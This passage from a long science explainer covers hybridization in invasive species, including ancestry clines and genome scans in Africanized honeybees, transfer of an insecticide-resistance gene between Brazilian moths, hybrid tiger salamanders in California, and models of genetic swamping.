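Calfee and her co-authors studied the places where the invasion has stalled. They netted bees on flowers along north–south transects of 646 kilometres in California and 878 kilometres in Argentina, and sequenced the genomes of 278 of them. They added 35 California genomes from earlier work, for a total of 313. They compared each genome with those of African (*scutellata*), eastern European and western European reference bees. They used one method to estimate the share of each bee's whole genome that came from each group, and another to infer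 which group each stretch of chromosome came from.

African ancestry fell from 77 percent in northern Argentina to under 5 percent in Buenos Aires Province, and from 42 percent in southern California to about zero at Davis, near Sacramento. Such a gradual change across space is an ancestry cline. The researchers described it with an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

A = M / (1 + e^(k(x − c)))

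Here A is a bee's share of African ancestry, x is its latitude in degrees from the equator, and M is the share towards the tropics, fixed at 84 percent, the figure for Brazil. The cline's centre, c, is the latitude at which A has dropped to half of M, or 42 percent. The cline's steepness is k. Biologists usually quote its width, 4/k, which is large when the change is gradual.

The centres of the two clines are at 32.72°N and 32.26°S, so their distances from the equator differ by less than half a degree. Yet the bees had travelled more than five times as far to reach the northern one. If African ancestry were thinning out with distance from Brazil, or still advancing at a steady pace, the two clines should not match so closely, and a model based on distance alone could not fit both. Climate is the most likely explanation, since bees with mostly African ancestry survive cold winters poorly.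 But latitude predicted ancestry better than any of the four temperature and rainfall measures the team tested, so it is still uncertain which feature of the climate sets the limit.

The change is also gradual. In Argentina, the average cline for a single genetic marker is about 960 kilometres wide, and the steepest is about 555. The team found no single gene that acts as a barrier, and the clines at 95 percent of markers were centred within 1.6 degrees of latitude of one another. Many genes of small effect seem to change together towards regions with colder winters.

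The label "Africanized" is rather loose. It covers both a bee in San Diego with 40 percent African ancestry and one in Panama with 90 percent. Calfee and her co-authors found no African gene that all such bees share.

### A whole genome on the move

A population that spreads quickly from a few founders usually loses genetic variation, because each new outpost starts from a handful of individuals. The bees show no marked loss. California's bees had lost no more diversity than Argentina's despite the much longer journey, and the drop at the cool end of each cline was about what their rising European ancestry would produce. (Within the African stretches of the genome, diversity did fall at the cool ends, which could be due to selection or to chance.)

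Twenty-six queens also make a larger founding population than they seem to, because each stores sperm from several drones. If each had mated with 12 drones, a cautious estimate, the queens and their stored sperm together held 26 × (2 + 12), or 364, copies of the genome. A swarm includes a mated queen and thousands of workers, so it avoids much of the difficulty a lone plant has in founding a population.

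Calfee's team found no place in the genome where African ancestry had disappeared, and none where it was below 10 percent across their California sample. If the bees had owed their success to a few powerful African genes, selection would have preserved those genes, but each round of crossing with resident European bees at the front of the advance would have reduced the African share of the rest of the genome. After thousands of kilometres, the bees at the front would have been essentially European, with a few African genes. African ancestry must therefore have been useful at a great many genes, or else crossing at the front was rarer than people assume.

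To find genes under especially strong selection, the researchers looked for places in the genome where African ancestry was unusually high or low. Neighbouring populations share a history, so a chance excess of African ancestry in one tends to appear in the next, and a naive test would count each appearance as independent evidence. To account for this, they measured how far populations deviated together across the whole genome and simulated 100,000 unselected genetic markers with the same pattern. They then looked for real markers where ancestry was more extreme than the simulations would predict.

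Thirteen regions passed the test for excess African ancestry on both continents. Eleven of them lie within about 1.5 million DNA letters of each other on chromosome 1, so there may be far fewer than 13 separate targets of selection. The regions hold 37 genes with signs of selection on both continents. Earlier studies had linked two of these genes to *Varroa* infestation, but the regions are broad and contain many genes, so this is only a lead for further research.

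No region showed an excess of European ancestry on both continents. In South America, one stretch of 1.4 million DNA letters on chromosome 11 stood out because western European ancestry had become common there. An earlier study had found the same stretch in Brazil, and Everitt, Wallberg and colleagues found reduced African ancestry in it in Colombian bees (*The Genomic Basis of Adaptation to High Elevations in Africanized Honey Bees*, 2023). Several different western European versions of the stretch had become common, so selection seems to have favoured something western European bees generally have rather than a single chance mutation. The stretch includes genes that may affect ovary size and foraging, but nobody has shown which one matters.

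### Did the cross make the invader?

That chromosome 11 stretch, a plausible case of adaptive introgression, is the best evidence that hybridization improved the bees. But California's bees show no comparable loss of African ancestry there, so they apparently didn't need it to spread that far. Calfee and colleagues think selection on the stretch began after the northern branch had left Brazil.

The overall share of African ancestry is also evidence against a large role for the cross. Twenty-six colonies escaped into a country where one beekeeper could own 600 hives. With no selection and thorough mixing, the African share of the descendants' genomes would have been tiny. Instead, the African genome largely replaced the European one. Its share in Brazil is 84 percent, between the 75 percent expected after one backcross to African bees and the 87.5 percent expected after two. Kadri, Harpur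 and colleagues (2016), in *A variant reference data set for the Africanized honeybee, Apis mellifera*, sampled 360 workers from 30 Brazilian colonies and found them genetically closer to African bees than to either European group.

Some hybrids seem to have been at a disadvantage. Mitochondria have their own DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring. In most regions of Mexico, wild-living colonies have a higher share of African mitochondria than of African ancestry in the rest of the genome. Aguilar-Aguilar and colleagues suggest that European queens often mated with African drones, but that colonies headed by their hybrid daughters did badly and died out. They infer this from the DNA of survivors, and faster-developing African queens may have taken over nests in other ways. Either way, strong heterosis in every hybrid would not produce this pattern.

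Africanized bees may have had hardly any European bees to cross with during part of their early advance. Records are sparse, but honeybees seem to have reached Brazil's Centre-West only in 1957 and the Amazon only in the 1960s.

European ancestry may still have helped the bees spread. Some of it persists far into the tropics, including western European ancestry, even though beekeepers no longer use western European bees much. Earlier work in Brazil interpreted several parts of the genome with unusually high European ancestry as signs of useful genes. Calfee's team attributes most of its disagreement with that work to its own stricter test, which seems right, although a strict test can also miss weak selection spread over many genes. European drones may have provided mates for the first African daughter queens, as resident plants do in the sea-rocket model. Near the climate limit, bees of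 mixed ancestry may do better than either parent, so crossing could have let African genes spread into cooler places than pure *scutellata* would have reached.

Africanized honeybees are certainly hybrids, but on balance they are weak evidence that hybridization caused an invasion. The traits that probably drove their spread were African, selection favoured African ancestry through most of the tropics, and the clearest European contribution was regional. The evidence fits a vigorous African bee that absorbed European genes better than it fits a harmless bee that became invasive through hybridization. A direct test would compare colonies of pure *scutellata*, Africanized and European bees side by side in several American climates, but regulators are unlikely to allow it.

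### "More aggressive than either parent"

People often describe the bees this way, usually meaning that they sting more. Testing the description requires comparing African, European and hybrid colonies.

Researchers have crossed Africanized with European bees and counted the stings that colonies left in a leather patch. First-generation hybrids stung the patch about as often as Africanized colonies did, while colonies backcrossed to European bees fell between the Africanized and European ones. Fierce defence therefore behaves largely as a dominant trait, and a hybrid can match its fiercer parent without exceeding it. This explains why European queens that mated with Africanized drones could produce workers that beekeepers found unmanageable. But the Africanized parents in these crosses were already hybrids, so the results don't show how a first-generation hybrid compares with pure *scutellata*.

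A hybrid that is fiercer than both parents is genetically possible. In Brazil, western European ancestry contributes to defensiveness as well as African ancestry, so transgressive segregation could have produced some unusually fierce colonies in later generations. Evidence from near the source of the invasion suggests that such colonies were not typical. Brandeburgo and colleagues compared measurements from around Ribeirão Preto, in the state of São Paulo, and found that the bees had become less hostile between 1965 and 1976.

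The genome scan also gives no sign that stinging drove the spread. Earlier crosses between defensive hybrid and gentle European colonies had located three major genomic regions that affect defence, but none overlaps a region that Calfee's team found under selection. Other genes also affect defence, so the scan may have missed selection on it.

### What selection did after the cross

The share of African ancestry varies widely by location. The studies used different methods and markers, so small differences between rows mean little.

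| Place | African ancestry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 90% | Zárate and colleagues |
| Costa Rica | 85% | Zárate and colleagues |
| Colombia, lowland | 85% | Everitt and colleagues |
| Chiapas, southern Mexico | 77% | Zárate and colleagues |
| Colombia, highland | 69% | Everitt and colleagues |
| Mexico, nationwide | 59% | Aguilar-Aguilar and colleagues |
| San Diego, California | 38% | Zárate and colleagues |
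| Puerto Rico | 35% | Genetti and Corbett-Detig |

The Colombian sites are in the same region, one at 320 metres above sea level and the other at 2,420. Everitt and colleagues sequenced 15 bees from the lower site and 14 from the higher one. The two populations differed in African ancestry by about 15 percentage points on average, and by 48 in the parts of the genome where they differed most. The highland bees had gained European ancestry in much the same parts of the genome as bees from cooler, more southerly areas of South America.

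Honeybees on East African mountains are adapted to altitude through two long stretches of chromosome that have flipped around. Everitt's team found no sign that these helped the highland bees in Colombia. Instead, European genes already in the mixed population seem to have helped those bees cope with the cold, so the cross did supply useful variation there. The study had only one site at each altitude, however, so some of the difference between the sites could be due to chance or local beekeeping.

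Beekeepers in Mexico have also tried to increase European ancestry in their hives, with limited success. The government has promoted European queens since 1984, before the Africanized bees arrived. Aguilar-Aguilar and colleagues sampled 509 colonies between 2017 and 2019 and found 57 percent African ancestry in managed hives and 61 percent in wild-living colonies nearby. The gap is small because an imported queen's daughters mate with local drones, most of which are Africanized. Selective breeding of local Africanized bees may work better. In Yucatán, it has produced colonies that make more honey, resist disease better and are less defensive.

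Puerto Rico's bees have changed the most. Africanized bees arrived around 1994, and early reports described them as highly aggressive. The government began eliminating aggressive hives. By 2006, researchers had found that the island's bees were about as gentle as European ones, though they were still small and resistant to mites.

Genetti and Corbett-Detig compared 30 Puerto Rican bees with 25 from Mesoamerica. The island bees averaged 65 percent European ancestry and the mainland bees 47 percent. The researchers looked for long unbroken stretches of DNA from one parental group, which form when selection makes a piece of chromosome common before recombination can break it up. In Puerto Rico they found 14 regions where selection seems to have favoured European ancestry and seven where it favoured African ancestry. On the mainland they found four European regions and two African ones. Some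 of the European regions are near genes that act in the brain, including genes for serotonin and glutamate receptors.

The scan cannot show what any of the 14 regions does, so they cannot be assumed to be genes for gentleness. One also appeared in the aggressive mainland bees, so it is unlikely to explain the difference in temperament. Only one matched a region from an earlier search for selection in the same island bees that used a different method. A small founding population can also produce patterns that resemble selection, though the island bees' loss of about a quarter of their genetic diversity affected African and European stretches of the genome alike.

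Regardless of those details, an aggressive hybrid population became gentle within about 12 years but kept its mite resistance. The result is close to the bee Kerr set out to breed in 1957. It also shows that traits that arrive together in an invader don't have to stay together after the lineages mix.

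## Genome surveys: invaders that pick up useful genes

In South American honeybees, one stretch of European DNA on chromosome 11 became common, while African ancestry prevailed across almost all the rest of the genome. Biologists search the genomes of other invaders for similar stretches because they may contain genes that hybridization introduced and selection then favoured. The clearest case so far involves two crop pests in Brazil, where the useful gene passed from the invader to the local species.

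### How to find a borrowed gene

Researchers first sample both lineages in places where they have never met, to learn where their genomes differ. They then sequence individuals from the area of contact, divide the genome into windows of, say, 100,000 DNA letters, and estimate how much of each window comes from the other lineage. If the two lineages have mixed only slightly, most windows contain little foreign DNA. A window where most individuals carry foreign DNA is a candidate for adaptive introgression.

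Suppose foreign DNA makes up 2 percent of an insect population's genome just after some crossing, and 40 generations later its share in one window is 75 percent. Gene frequencies can change by chance, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. With 10,000 breeding adults, the standard deviation of this chance change over 40 generations is about 0.6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise. With 50 adults it is about 8 points, and among thousands of windows a few might reach 75 percent without any selection. If selection was responsible, each foreign copy must have left, on average, about 13 percent more copies per generation than each local copy did.

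Two species can also share a variant because both inherited it from their common ancestor. The length of the shared segment helps to rule this out. Recombination shortens segments over generations, so a recently transferred variant sits in a longer shared segment than one inherited from a distant ancestor.

Another check compares a population that lives alongside the other species with a population of its own species that has never met it. Researchers count the new variants that only the first population shares with the other species (n₁) and those that only the second population shares with it (n₂). A more distant relative shows which variants are new. The result is the D-statistic:

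D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Variants left over from the common ancestor should appear equally often in both counts, which makes D about zero. Counts of 5,600 and 4,400 would give a D of 0.12, which is a sign of crossing if there are enough data to rule out chance.

### Two moths in Brazil

In 2013 entomologists reported the cotton bollworm, *Helicoverpa armigera*, in Brazil, the first record of this Old World moth in the Americas. Its caterpillars feed on more than 300 plant species, and it has evolved resistance to almost every group of insecticides. Its closest relative, the corn earworm (*H. zea*), already lived in the Americas. The earworm eats fewer kinds of plants, and many major insecticides still killed it. The two species had diverged about 1.5 million years earlier.

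Bollworms and earworms don't cross easily. The males have a long, spiral extension of the penis, which is much larger in the earworm, and mismatched pairs sometimes get stuck together and die without reproducing. But some matings produce fertile hybrids. Anderson, Oakeshott and colleagues (2018), in *Hybridization and gene flow in the mega-pest lineage of moth, Helicoverpa*, identified nine Brazilian moths of mixed ancestry. One resembled a first-generation hybrid, and the other eight were mostly bollworm with scattered pieces of earworm DNA. All the bollworms they examined carried *CYP337B3*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down pyrethroid insecticides.

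In *Invasive insect hybridizes with local pests*, a commentary on these results, James Mallet thought resistance might not reach the local earworm, because backcrosses to it seemed rare. He was just as worried about the reverse possibility, that genes from the locally adapted earworm would help the bollworm spread.

Later samples gave different results. In *Adaptive introgression across semipermeable species boundaries*, Valencia-Montoya, Elfekih and colleagues (2019) analysed the genomes of 137 moths: Brazilian moths from around 2013 and 2017, earworms from before the invasion and from the United States, and bollworms from the Old World. The figures here come from their preprint, and the peer-reviewed 2020 version reaches the same conclusions.

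| Brazilian population | D, 2013 | D, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Bollworm (invader) | 0.120 | 0.026 |
| Earworm (local) | 0.007 (not significant) | 0.055 |

In 2013, the invading bollworms carried earworm DNA in many parts of the genome. By 2017, they carried much less, in shorter pieces. The researchers infer that selection removed it, although new bollworms arriving from overseas could also have diluted it.

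The resistance gene moved in the opposite direction, from the invader to the local species. By 2017, 14 of the 18 earworms sampled carried *CYP337B3*. On a scale of genetic difference from 0 (the same variants at the same frequencies) to 1 (no shared variants), the two species in Brazil averaged 0.50 but scored only 0.14 around this gene, on chromosome 15. Brazilian and North American earworms scored about 0.01 across the genome and differed sharply only in this region.

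The Brazilian earworms probably got *CYP337B3* from the invaders rather than evolving it themselves, because their sequence was exactly the same as the invaders'. The gene is a fusion of parts of two other genes, and *Multiple recombination events between two cytochrome P450 loci* found at least eight versions of it in bollworms around the world, which probably arose separately. A version that had arisen separately in the earworms would probably have differed from the invaders' version.

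So the local species, not the invader, gained from the cross, and Brazilian farmers now face two pests with pyrethroid resistance instead of one. The bollworm was already resistant when it arrived, and no earworm segment became nearly as common in the bollworm as the resistance gene did in the earworm. Crossing may still have helped the bollworm by providing mates during its early expansion, as in the sea-rocket model, but the survey can't test this.

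The gene *CYP337B3* has also reached North America. *Rapid Adaptation and Interspecific Introgression in the North American Crop Pest* reports on 237 earworm genomes from ten sites. Two earworms caught in Texas in 2019 had bollworm DNA in a 4-million-letter region that includes the gene.

### Weedy rice and a gene from the crop

Weedy rice is the same species as cultivated rice and grows among it as a weed. According to *Call of the wild rice*, it can cut harvests by more than 80 percent if farmers don't control it. *Escape to Ferality* traces the two main types in the southern United States to contaminants in seed from Asia.

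Weedy rice is so similar to cultivated rice that herbicides could hardly kill one and spare the other. In the early 2000s, seed companies introduced rice with a change in the *ALS* gene that let it survive imidazolinone herbicides. *Legacy of Recurrent Gene Flow and Evidence of Independent Evolution* notes that resistant weedy rice appeared only three to four years after farmers adopted the new varieties.

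This was fast for a plant that mostly fertilises itself. *Evolutionary and social consequences of introgression of nontransgenic herbicide resistance* explains that spraying removes most susceptible weeds, so resistant plants supply most of the pollen for the next generation. If each spraying kills 99 percent of susceptible plants, resistant plants that start as one weed in 10,000 will make up about half the survivors after two seasons, other things being equal. A few crosses between crop and weed would therefore have been enough.

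For *Genomic revolution of US weedy rice*, Wedger, Roma-Burgos and Olsen (2022) sequenced 48 recent weedy plants and found that most descended from crosses with the crop. Many had the crop's resistant version of *ALS*, but their genomes had since become more like those of their weedy ancestors. Selection seems to have kept the resistance while removing much of the crop's other DNA. *Scientists’ warning on genetic pollution* (Theodoropoulos, Stewart and Wielstra, 2025) cites a 2024 follow-up by Wedger's group for the same transfer of resistance.

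Weedy rice gained a useful gene from this cross, and the gene almost certainly helped it survive in sprayed fields. But it was a serious weed long before anyone grew resistant rice, so the cross did not make it one.

### Cold tolerance from a relative

Hybridization with *Rhododendron catawbiense*, a relative from the Appalachian Mountains of North America, may have helped *R. ponticum* tolerate the colder parts of Britain. Milne and Abbott examined 260 naturalised plants from the British Isles and found *R. catawbiense* DNA in 27, which came disproportionately from the coldest regions. *Evidence of ecological niche shift in Rhododendron ponticum (L.) in Britain* later found the plant's distribution compatible with this explanation, though it considered only climate. However, gardeners deliberately crossed *R. ponticum* with hardier species and may have selected the hardiest hybrids before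 any escaped.

Erfmeier, Tsaliki and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic and phenotypic differentiation between invasive and native Rhododendron (Ericaceae) taxa*, tested invasive rhododendrons from Ireland for North American ancestry. They compared 24 of these plants with equal numbers of *R. ponticum* from Spain and Georgia and of two North American species. The Irish plants were genetically indistinguishable from the Spanish ones and showed no sign of North American ancestry.

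The team also froze pieces of leaf and measured the salts that leaked from damaged cells. Leakage reached half its maximum at −14.3 °C in Irish plants and −16.3 °C in Spanish ones. The estimate for *R. catawbiense* was −36.9 °C, extrapolated from a main series of tests that stopped at −30 °C. The invasive Irish plants were therefore the least cold-hardy. Their seeds germinated about as well as those of *R. catawbiense*, and better than Spanish seeds. Without the genetic data, this similarity could have been mistaken for evidence of hybridization, but the researchers concluded that it had evolved independently.

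These results rule out cold tolerance acquired through hybridization only for Ireland, where winters are mild and where Milne and Abbott had found no American DNA either. The original claim mainly concerned eastern Scotland, where Erfmeier and her co-authors still consider it plausible. They recommend genetic and frost tests on plants from across the British Isles.

Biologists had similar expectations of *Sphagneticola trilobata*, a creeping South American plant that people introduced to South China as ground cover in the 1970s and that soon escaped. It crosses with a native relative, *S. calendulacea*, which tolerates cold better and grows further north. If the invader acquired the native's cold tolerance, it might spread north too.

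In *Responses of the Hybrid between Sphagneticola trilobata and Sphagneticola calendulacea*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2015) kept potted cuttings of the invader (*S. trilobata*), the native (*S. calendulacea*) and their hybrid at 4 °C in weak light. After 16 days, the native was still green, the hybrid was badly damaged and the invader was almost dead. Four days later, the hybrid and the invader were dead, but some of the native's leaves survived. Photosynthesis had fallen about as low in the hybrid as in the invader. The researchers therefore did not expect the existing hybrids to extend the invader's range soon.

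The experiment used plants from a single botanical garden and did not include backcrosses. Backcrosses matter most because they could in principle combine the native's cold tolerance with the invader's growth, even if the first hybrids do not. So far, it is only a possibility that native genes will help this invader spread north.

### Mixed genomes without a known benefit

In other invaders, genetic surveys have found plenty of mixing but no gene that clearly helped. Shore crabs in Japan descend from two European species, *Carcinus maenas* from the Atlantic and *C. aestuarii* from the Mediterranean. *Interspecific Hybridization and Mitochondrial Introgression in Invasive Carcinus Shore Crabs* (Darling, 2011) examined 159 of these crabs and found *C. maenas* mitochondria in 51. But the rest of their genome was about 99 percent *C. aestuarii*, whichever mitochondria they had. If the crossing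 had been recent, crabs with *C. maenas* mitochondria should have had more *C. maenas* DNA elsewhere in the genome. Darling concludes that the species probably crossed before the crabs reached Japan.

The *C. maenas* mitochondria occurred in 89 percent of the crabs from Dokai Bay but only 25 percent of those from Tokyo Bay, where the invasion began. The difference could be due to selection as the crabs spread, or to chance if only a few crabs founded the Dokai population. A small number of founders could also explain why the Dokai sample lacked 14 of the 37 genetic variants found in Tokyo Bay, although some were missing because the sample was only 18 crabs.

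Bighead and silver carp rarely interbreed in their native rivers but do so extensively in the Mississippi basin. According to *Resolving the genetic paradox of invasions*, some first-generation (F1) hybrids there have twisted gill rakers, the comb-like structures that filter food, and F1 fish can also be in poorer condition than pure fish. Yet early-generation hybrids are more likely to disperse and are more common at the invasion fronts. They may be better colonisers, or fish at the front may have fewer potential mates of their own species. In hatchery crosses, more than 90 percent of hybrid embryos were viable, so crossing does little harm at that stage. The researchers sequenced the full genomes of only one pure fish of each species and two hybrids, which is too few to search for genome segments favoured by selection.

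*Associations between genomic ancestry, genome size and capitula morphology* covers 20 populations of meadow knapweed, but the researchers had no reference genome, so they could not put their short DNA fragments in order and look for long foreign segments. The two parental lineages have also mixed so thoroughly that one borrowed gene would be hard to pick out. Some hybrids have flower-head traits outside the range of both parents, but nobody knows whether this helps them spread.

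### Was the borrowed gene necessary?

A good genome survey can show that selection favoured a foreign segment, but it usually can't show which gene in the segment was useful. The moths were an exception because biochemists already knew what the *CYP337B3* enzyme does to pyrethroids.

Showing that a lineage needed the borrowed gene is harder, because the lineage might have acquired the same ability without crossing. In Wedger and her co-authors' survey of weedy rice, some plants showed no sign of hybrid origin and had apparently evolved herbicide resistance independently. Selection also favoured a variant of another gene, *CYP333B3*, in North American earworms with no bollworm ancestry. Its estimated advantage of about 5 percent was enough to explain how mutations in the gene went from rare to nearly universal in about 20 years. Crossing may therefore have sped up adaptation without being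 the only way to achieve it.

These surveys can also miss benefits of hybridization. If a cross helps mainly by giving isolated founders mates, or by making the first generation vigorous, selection may not favour any particular foreign segment afterwards. An invader's genome could then lack such a segment even if crossing was important when the invasion began.

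## Native species replaced by hybrids

The two Brazilian moth species stayed distinct after one resistance gene crossed between them. But some native species have much of their genome replaced by an introduced relative's genes, or waste so many matings on the relative that their populations collapse. This can happen even when the hybrids are less fit than the natives.

### Two routes to loss

In demographic swamping, hybrids are sterile or survive poorly, so natives waste every egg that the other species fertilises, and their population may fail to replace itself. In genetic swamping, hybrids are fertile and survive reasonably well, so they can breed with natives until no pure natives remain, though native genes can persist in the mixed population.

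A mating rule from Quilodrán, Austerlitz and colleagues (2018), in *Cryptic Biological Invasions*, makes it possible to follow both processes over generations. A female's chance of mating with a particular kind of male depends on how common he is and on an interbreeding success rate, γ, which is 1 if the two kinds cross freely and 0 if they never do. If N natives live among I introduced animals, the share of native females' matings that are with other natives is

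N / (N + γI)

Suppose that all hybrids die, mating is random (γ = 1), 100 introduced animals are present in every generation, and the native population would otherwise grow by 20 percent a generation. With 400 natives, a fifth of the native females' matings produce no surviving offspring, so the next generation has 400 × 1.2 × 0.8, or 384 natives. The share of matings lost this way increases as natives become rarer. After ten generations 107 natives are left, and after 14 there is about one. If the population had started with more than 500 natives, it would have grown.

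To illustrate genetic swamping, suppose instead that hybrids are as fit as other animals and that the 100 introduced animals arrive only once. A pure native needs two pure native parents, so if pure natives make up a share p of one generation, they make up p² of the next.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natives left if hybrids die | 400 | 384 | 366 | 344 | 320 | 293 |
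| Pure natives if hybrids thrive | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Native share of genes if hybrids thrive | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Pure natives vanish within about five generations, although four-fifths of the genes in the population are still native. Whether this counts as extinction depends on how strictly the species is defined, and models that define it differently give very different forecasts. *Hybridization and extinction* (Todesco, Pascual and colleagues, 2016) compares several. A 2001 model by Wolf and colleagues counted a plant as native only if it had no hybrid ancestry. The native species always died out unless each species competed at least three times as well in its own habitat as in the other's. Buerkle and colleagues assigned plants to a species by only two fertility genes and also let the two species specialise in different habitats. Both species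 survived with a stable zone of hybrids in 84 percent of their simulations, and one species died out in only 14 percent.

One gene is too few to model how hybrids replace a native species. In Huxel's 1999 model, a single gene with two versions determined an animal's species, so half the offspring of a hybrid and a native counted as pure natives. As an artefact of this, the native species seemed to survive well when hybrids were fit. Quilodrán and colleagues found that their results stabilized once they simulated three or more genes.

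In published field studies, genetic swamping seems to be a much more common threat than demographic swamping. Todesco and colleagues reviewed 143 cases of hybridization and judged that it threatened a species or population with extinction in 69. Genetic swamping was the danger in 87 percent of those. They searched for papers that mention extinction, so the proportion of threatened cases is probably too high. Demographic swamping also occurs. According to *Evolutionary principles guiding amphibian conservation*, Fowler's toad has declined partly because it crosses with the Gulf Coast toad and the hybrids do badly. The risk of extinction also depends on which species provides the eggs. In Todesco's survey, hybridization posed an extinction threat in 90 percent of the cases where the rarer species tended to be the mother, compared with 14 percent of those where the more common species did.

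Quilodrán and colleagues also applied their model to New Zealand, where introduced mallards have largely replaced the native grey duck. The model best fit the hybrid frequencies recorded in the 1980s when the interbreeding success rate was 0.7 and the environment could support twice as many mallards as grey ducks. In the simulation, hybrids that resemble grey ducks rise to about a quarter of the population within a few generations and compete with the remaining natives. Hybrids closer to mallards then displace them, and pure mallards eventually replace all the other ducks. The fitted model gives hybrids no advantage of their own, even while they are replacing natives. Mallards have larger potential numbers and are stronger competitors, though the researchers assumed the competitive advantage from field reports.

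### Tiger salamanders in California

The California tiger salamander lives mostly in rodent burrows and comes out in the winter rains to breed in temporary pools. Its larvae usually need at least 90 days in water before they can live on land. In the 1940s and 1950s, bait dealers brought in larvae of a related species, the barred tiger salamander, mostly from Texas and New Mexico. These larvae, known as waterdogs, grow much larger than the native's, and bass anglers used them as live bait. The dealers released thousands, nearly all in the northern Salinas Valley, south of San Francisco.

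The two species had been apart for at least three million years, but they produced fertile hybrids. *Estimating ancestry and heterozygosity of hybrids using molecular markers* estimates that they have interbred in the valley for roughly 20 to 30 generations and that first-generation hybrids are extremely unlikely to remain there.

Hybrid larvae often do better than native ones. Fitzpatrick and Shaffer (2007), in *Hybrid vigor between native and introduced salamanders raises new challenges for conservation*, measured how larvae of different ancestry survived in wild ponds. According to Live Science's summary, *Slimy Salamanders Caught Crossbreeding*, hybrids were more likely to survive than either parent species. The populations had been mixing for many generations, so this can't simply be the brief vigour of a first cross. However, many first-generation embryos die, and *Retention of low-fitness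 genotypes over six decades of admixture* reports that some low-fitness hybrid genotypes have persisted since the introductions.

Some hybrid larvae also survived die-offs in ponds near farmland that killed all the native larvae, though 56 percent of the hybrids died. Maureen Ryan and colleagues, whose study abstract appears in Serpent Research's *Hybrid salamander larvae survive pesticides* (2012), suspected pesticides because of spraying records for nearby fields and changes in the ponds' invertebrates and algae, but this evidence is indirect.

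Replacing the native salamander with a similar-looking hybrid also affects other species in the pond. Ryan, Johnson and Fitzpatrick tested hybrids in artificial ponds in 2009, and the hybrids grew larger than either parent species, according to Strickland's *Invasive Salamander Carries on Endangered Genes While Killing off Natives* (2009). *Rapid fixation of non-native alleles revealed by genome-wide SNP analysis* cites an experiment in which salamanders with a lot of introduced ancestry ate far more of the other native amphibians than pure California tiger salamanders did. One reason is that hybrids remain larvae for longer, as Theodoropoulos and colleagues point out, so they have more time to eat tadpoles.

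Ranchers have unintentionally helped the hybrids. Livestock ponds hold water much longer than natural pools, and introduced genes are more common in them. In an experiment with 14 constructed ponds, drying the ponds early reduced the hybrids' advantage but didn't eliminate it. *Building genomically‐informed demographic models to guide management of invasive hybrids* (Cooper, Messerman and colleagues, 2025) later found that draining ponds earlier hurts natives as well. In its simulations, ten extra days of water raised a population's growth rate by 17 percent, while a 25-percentage-point increase in the share of hybrids raised it by 6.5 percent. About 70 percent of the simulated populations in ponds that held water for 80 days died out within a century.

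That advantage is well established only for larvae. Cooper and colleagues had to use native adults' survival and growth figures for hybrid adults, and they mention recent data suggesting that hybrids may be at a metabolic disadvantage on land. Hybrids that survive better as larvae but do worse as adults might leave no more descendants than natives.

### The genes that seemed to race ahead

For years, the salamanders were a leading example of introduced genes spreading by selection far beyond the introduced animals. In *Rapid spread of invasive genes into a threatened native species*, Fitzpatrick, Johnson and colleagues (2010) examined 68 genetic markers in 44 ponds along more than 200 kilometres, from the release sites into the range of the pure native species. The introduced versions of 65 markers were common around the release sites, then almost disappeared near the northernmost one. For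 the other three markers, versions that the researchers took to be introduced were still very common up to 94 kilometres further north.

Chance was an unlikely explanation. The researchers simulated, without selection, a row of 100 populations that exchanged migrants, and no marker behaved like those three markers in tens of thousands of runs. They concluded that selection had spread three pieces of the introduced genome across the landscape in about 60 years.

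That conclusion has not held up. In 2024 Fitzpatrick and three colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the original study, published *New Evidence Contradicts the Rapid Spread of Invasive Genes into a Threatened Native Species*. Cooper and colleagues cite it when they state that the introduced salamanders have spread less than biologists believed. The 2010 paper had discussed the possibility that the three markers did not distinguish the species and that the pattern was natural variation among native salamanders. It called this unlikely because the markers had separated the species in a sample of 20 natives from ten ponds. The simulations couldn't rule this out, since they assumed that the genes were introduced and tested whether such genes could have spread so far by chance.

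The other 65 markers still show heavy mixing around the release sites and little beyond them. The researchers estimated the introduced share of the markers around those sites at about 71 percent. Better larval survival probably contributed to this, but so did the release of thousands of animals, and present-day frequencies alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

### Trout that spread despite poorer hybrids

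Rainbow trout are native to the Pacific basin, and people have stocked them in lakes and rivers around the world. In the northern Rocky Mountains, they interbreed with the native westslope cutthroat trout. In *Patterns of hybridization among cutthroat trout and rainbow trout*, McKelvey, Young and colleagues (2016) tested 3,865 fish from 188 sites on 129 streams in western Montana and northern Idaho. Only 37 percent of the sites held nothing but pure westslope cutthroat.

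These hybrids seem to reproduce less successfully than the natives. Muhlfeld and colleagues found that both male and female westslope cutthroat had significantly lower reproductive success the more rainbow ancestry they had, according to *An evaluation of the potential factors affecting lifetime reproductive success in salmonids*. Hybrids between introduced brook trout and native white-spotted charr in Japan also leave fewer offspring than either parent species. *Maladaptive secondary sexual characteristics reduce the reproductive success of hybrids* (Fukui, May‐McNally and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to sexual traits that suit neither species' way of breeding.

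Yet hybridization between rainbow and cutthroat trout has spread rapidly during 30 years of accelerated warming. Rainbow genes might help fish cope with heat, an advantage that offspring counts from a cooler stream could miss. *Local environments, not invasive hybridization, influence cardiac performance of native trout* tested this by warming fish from three streams and recording their maximum heart rate and the temperature at which their heartbeat became irregular. The results differed between streams, but rainbow ancestry had no significant effect. Heat tolerance involves more than the heart, so rainbow genes could still help, but so far the idea lacks support.

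Continued immigration can explain the spread without any advantage. Suppose newcomers make up a fraction m of the breeding fish in each generation, and each introduced copy of a gene leaves a fraction s fewer copies than a native one. Under the simplest model, in which m is smaller than s, the introduced share of that gene settles at

m / s

If introduced copies of a gene leave 10 percent fewer descendants than native copies and newcomers are 2 percent of the breeders, the introduced share levels off at 20 percent. With 5 percent newcomers it levels off at half, and with 10 percent or more the native version eventually disappears, even though selection favours it throughout. Hybrids can therefore replace a native population that reproduces better than they do, as long as enough stocked fish or their descendants keep arriving.

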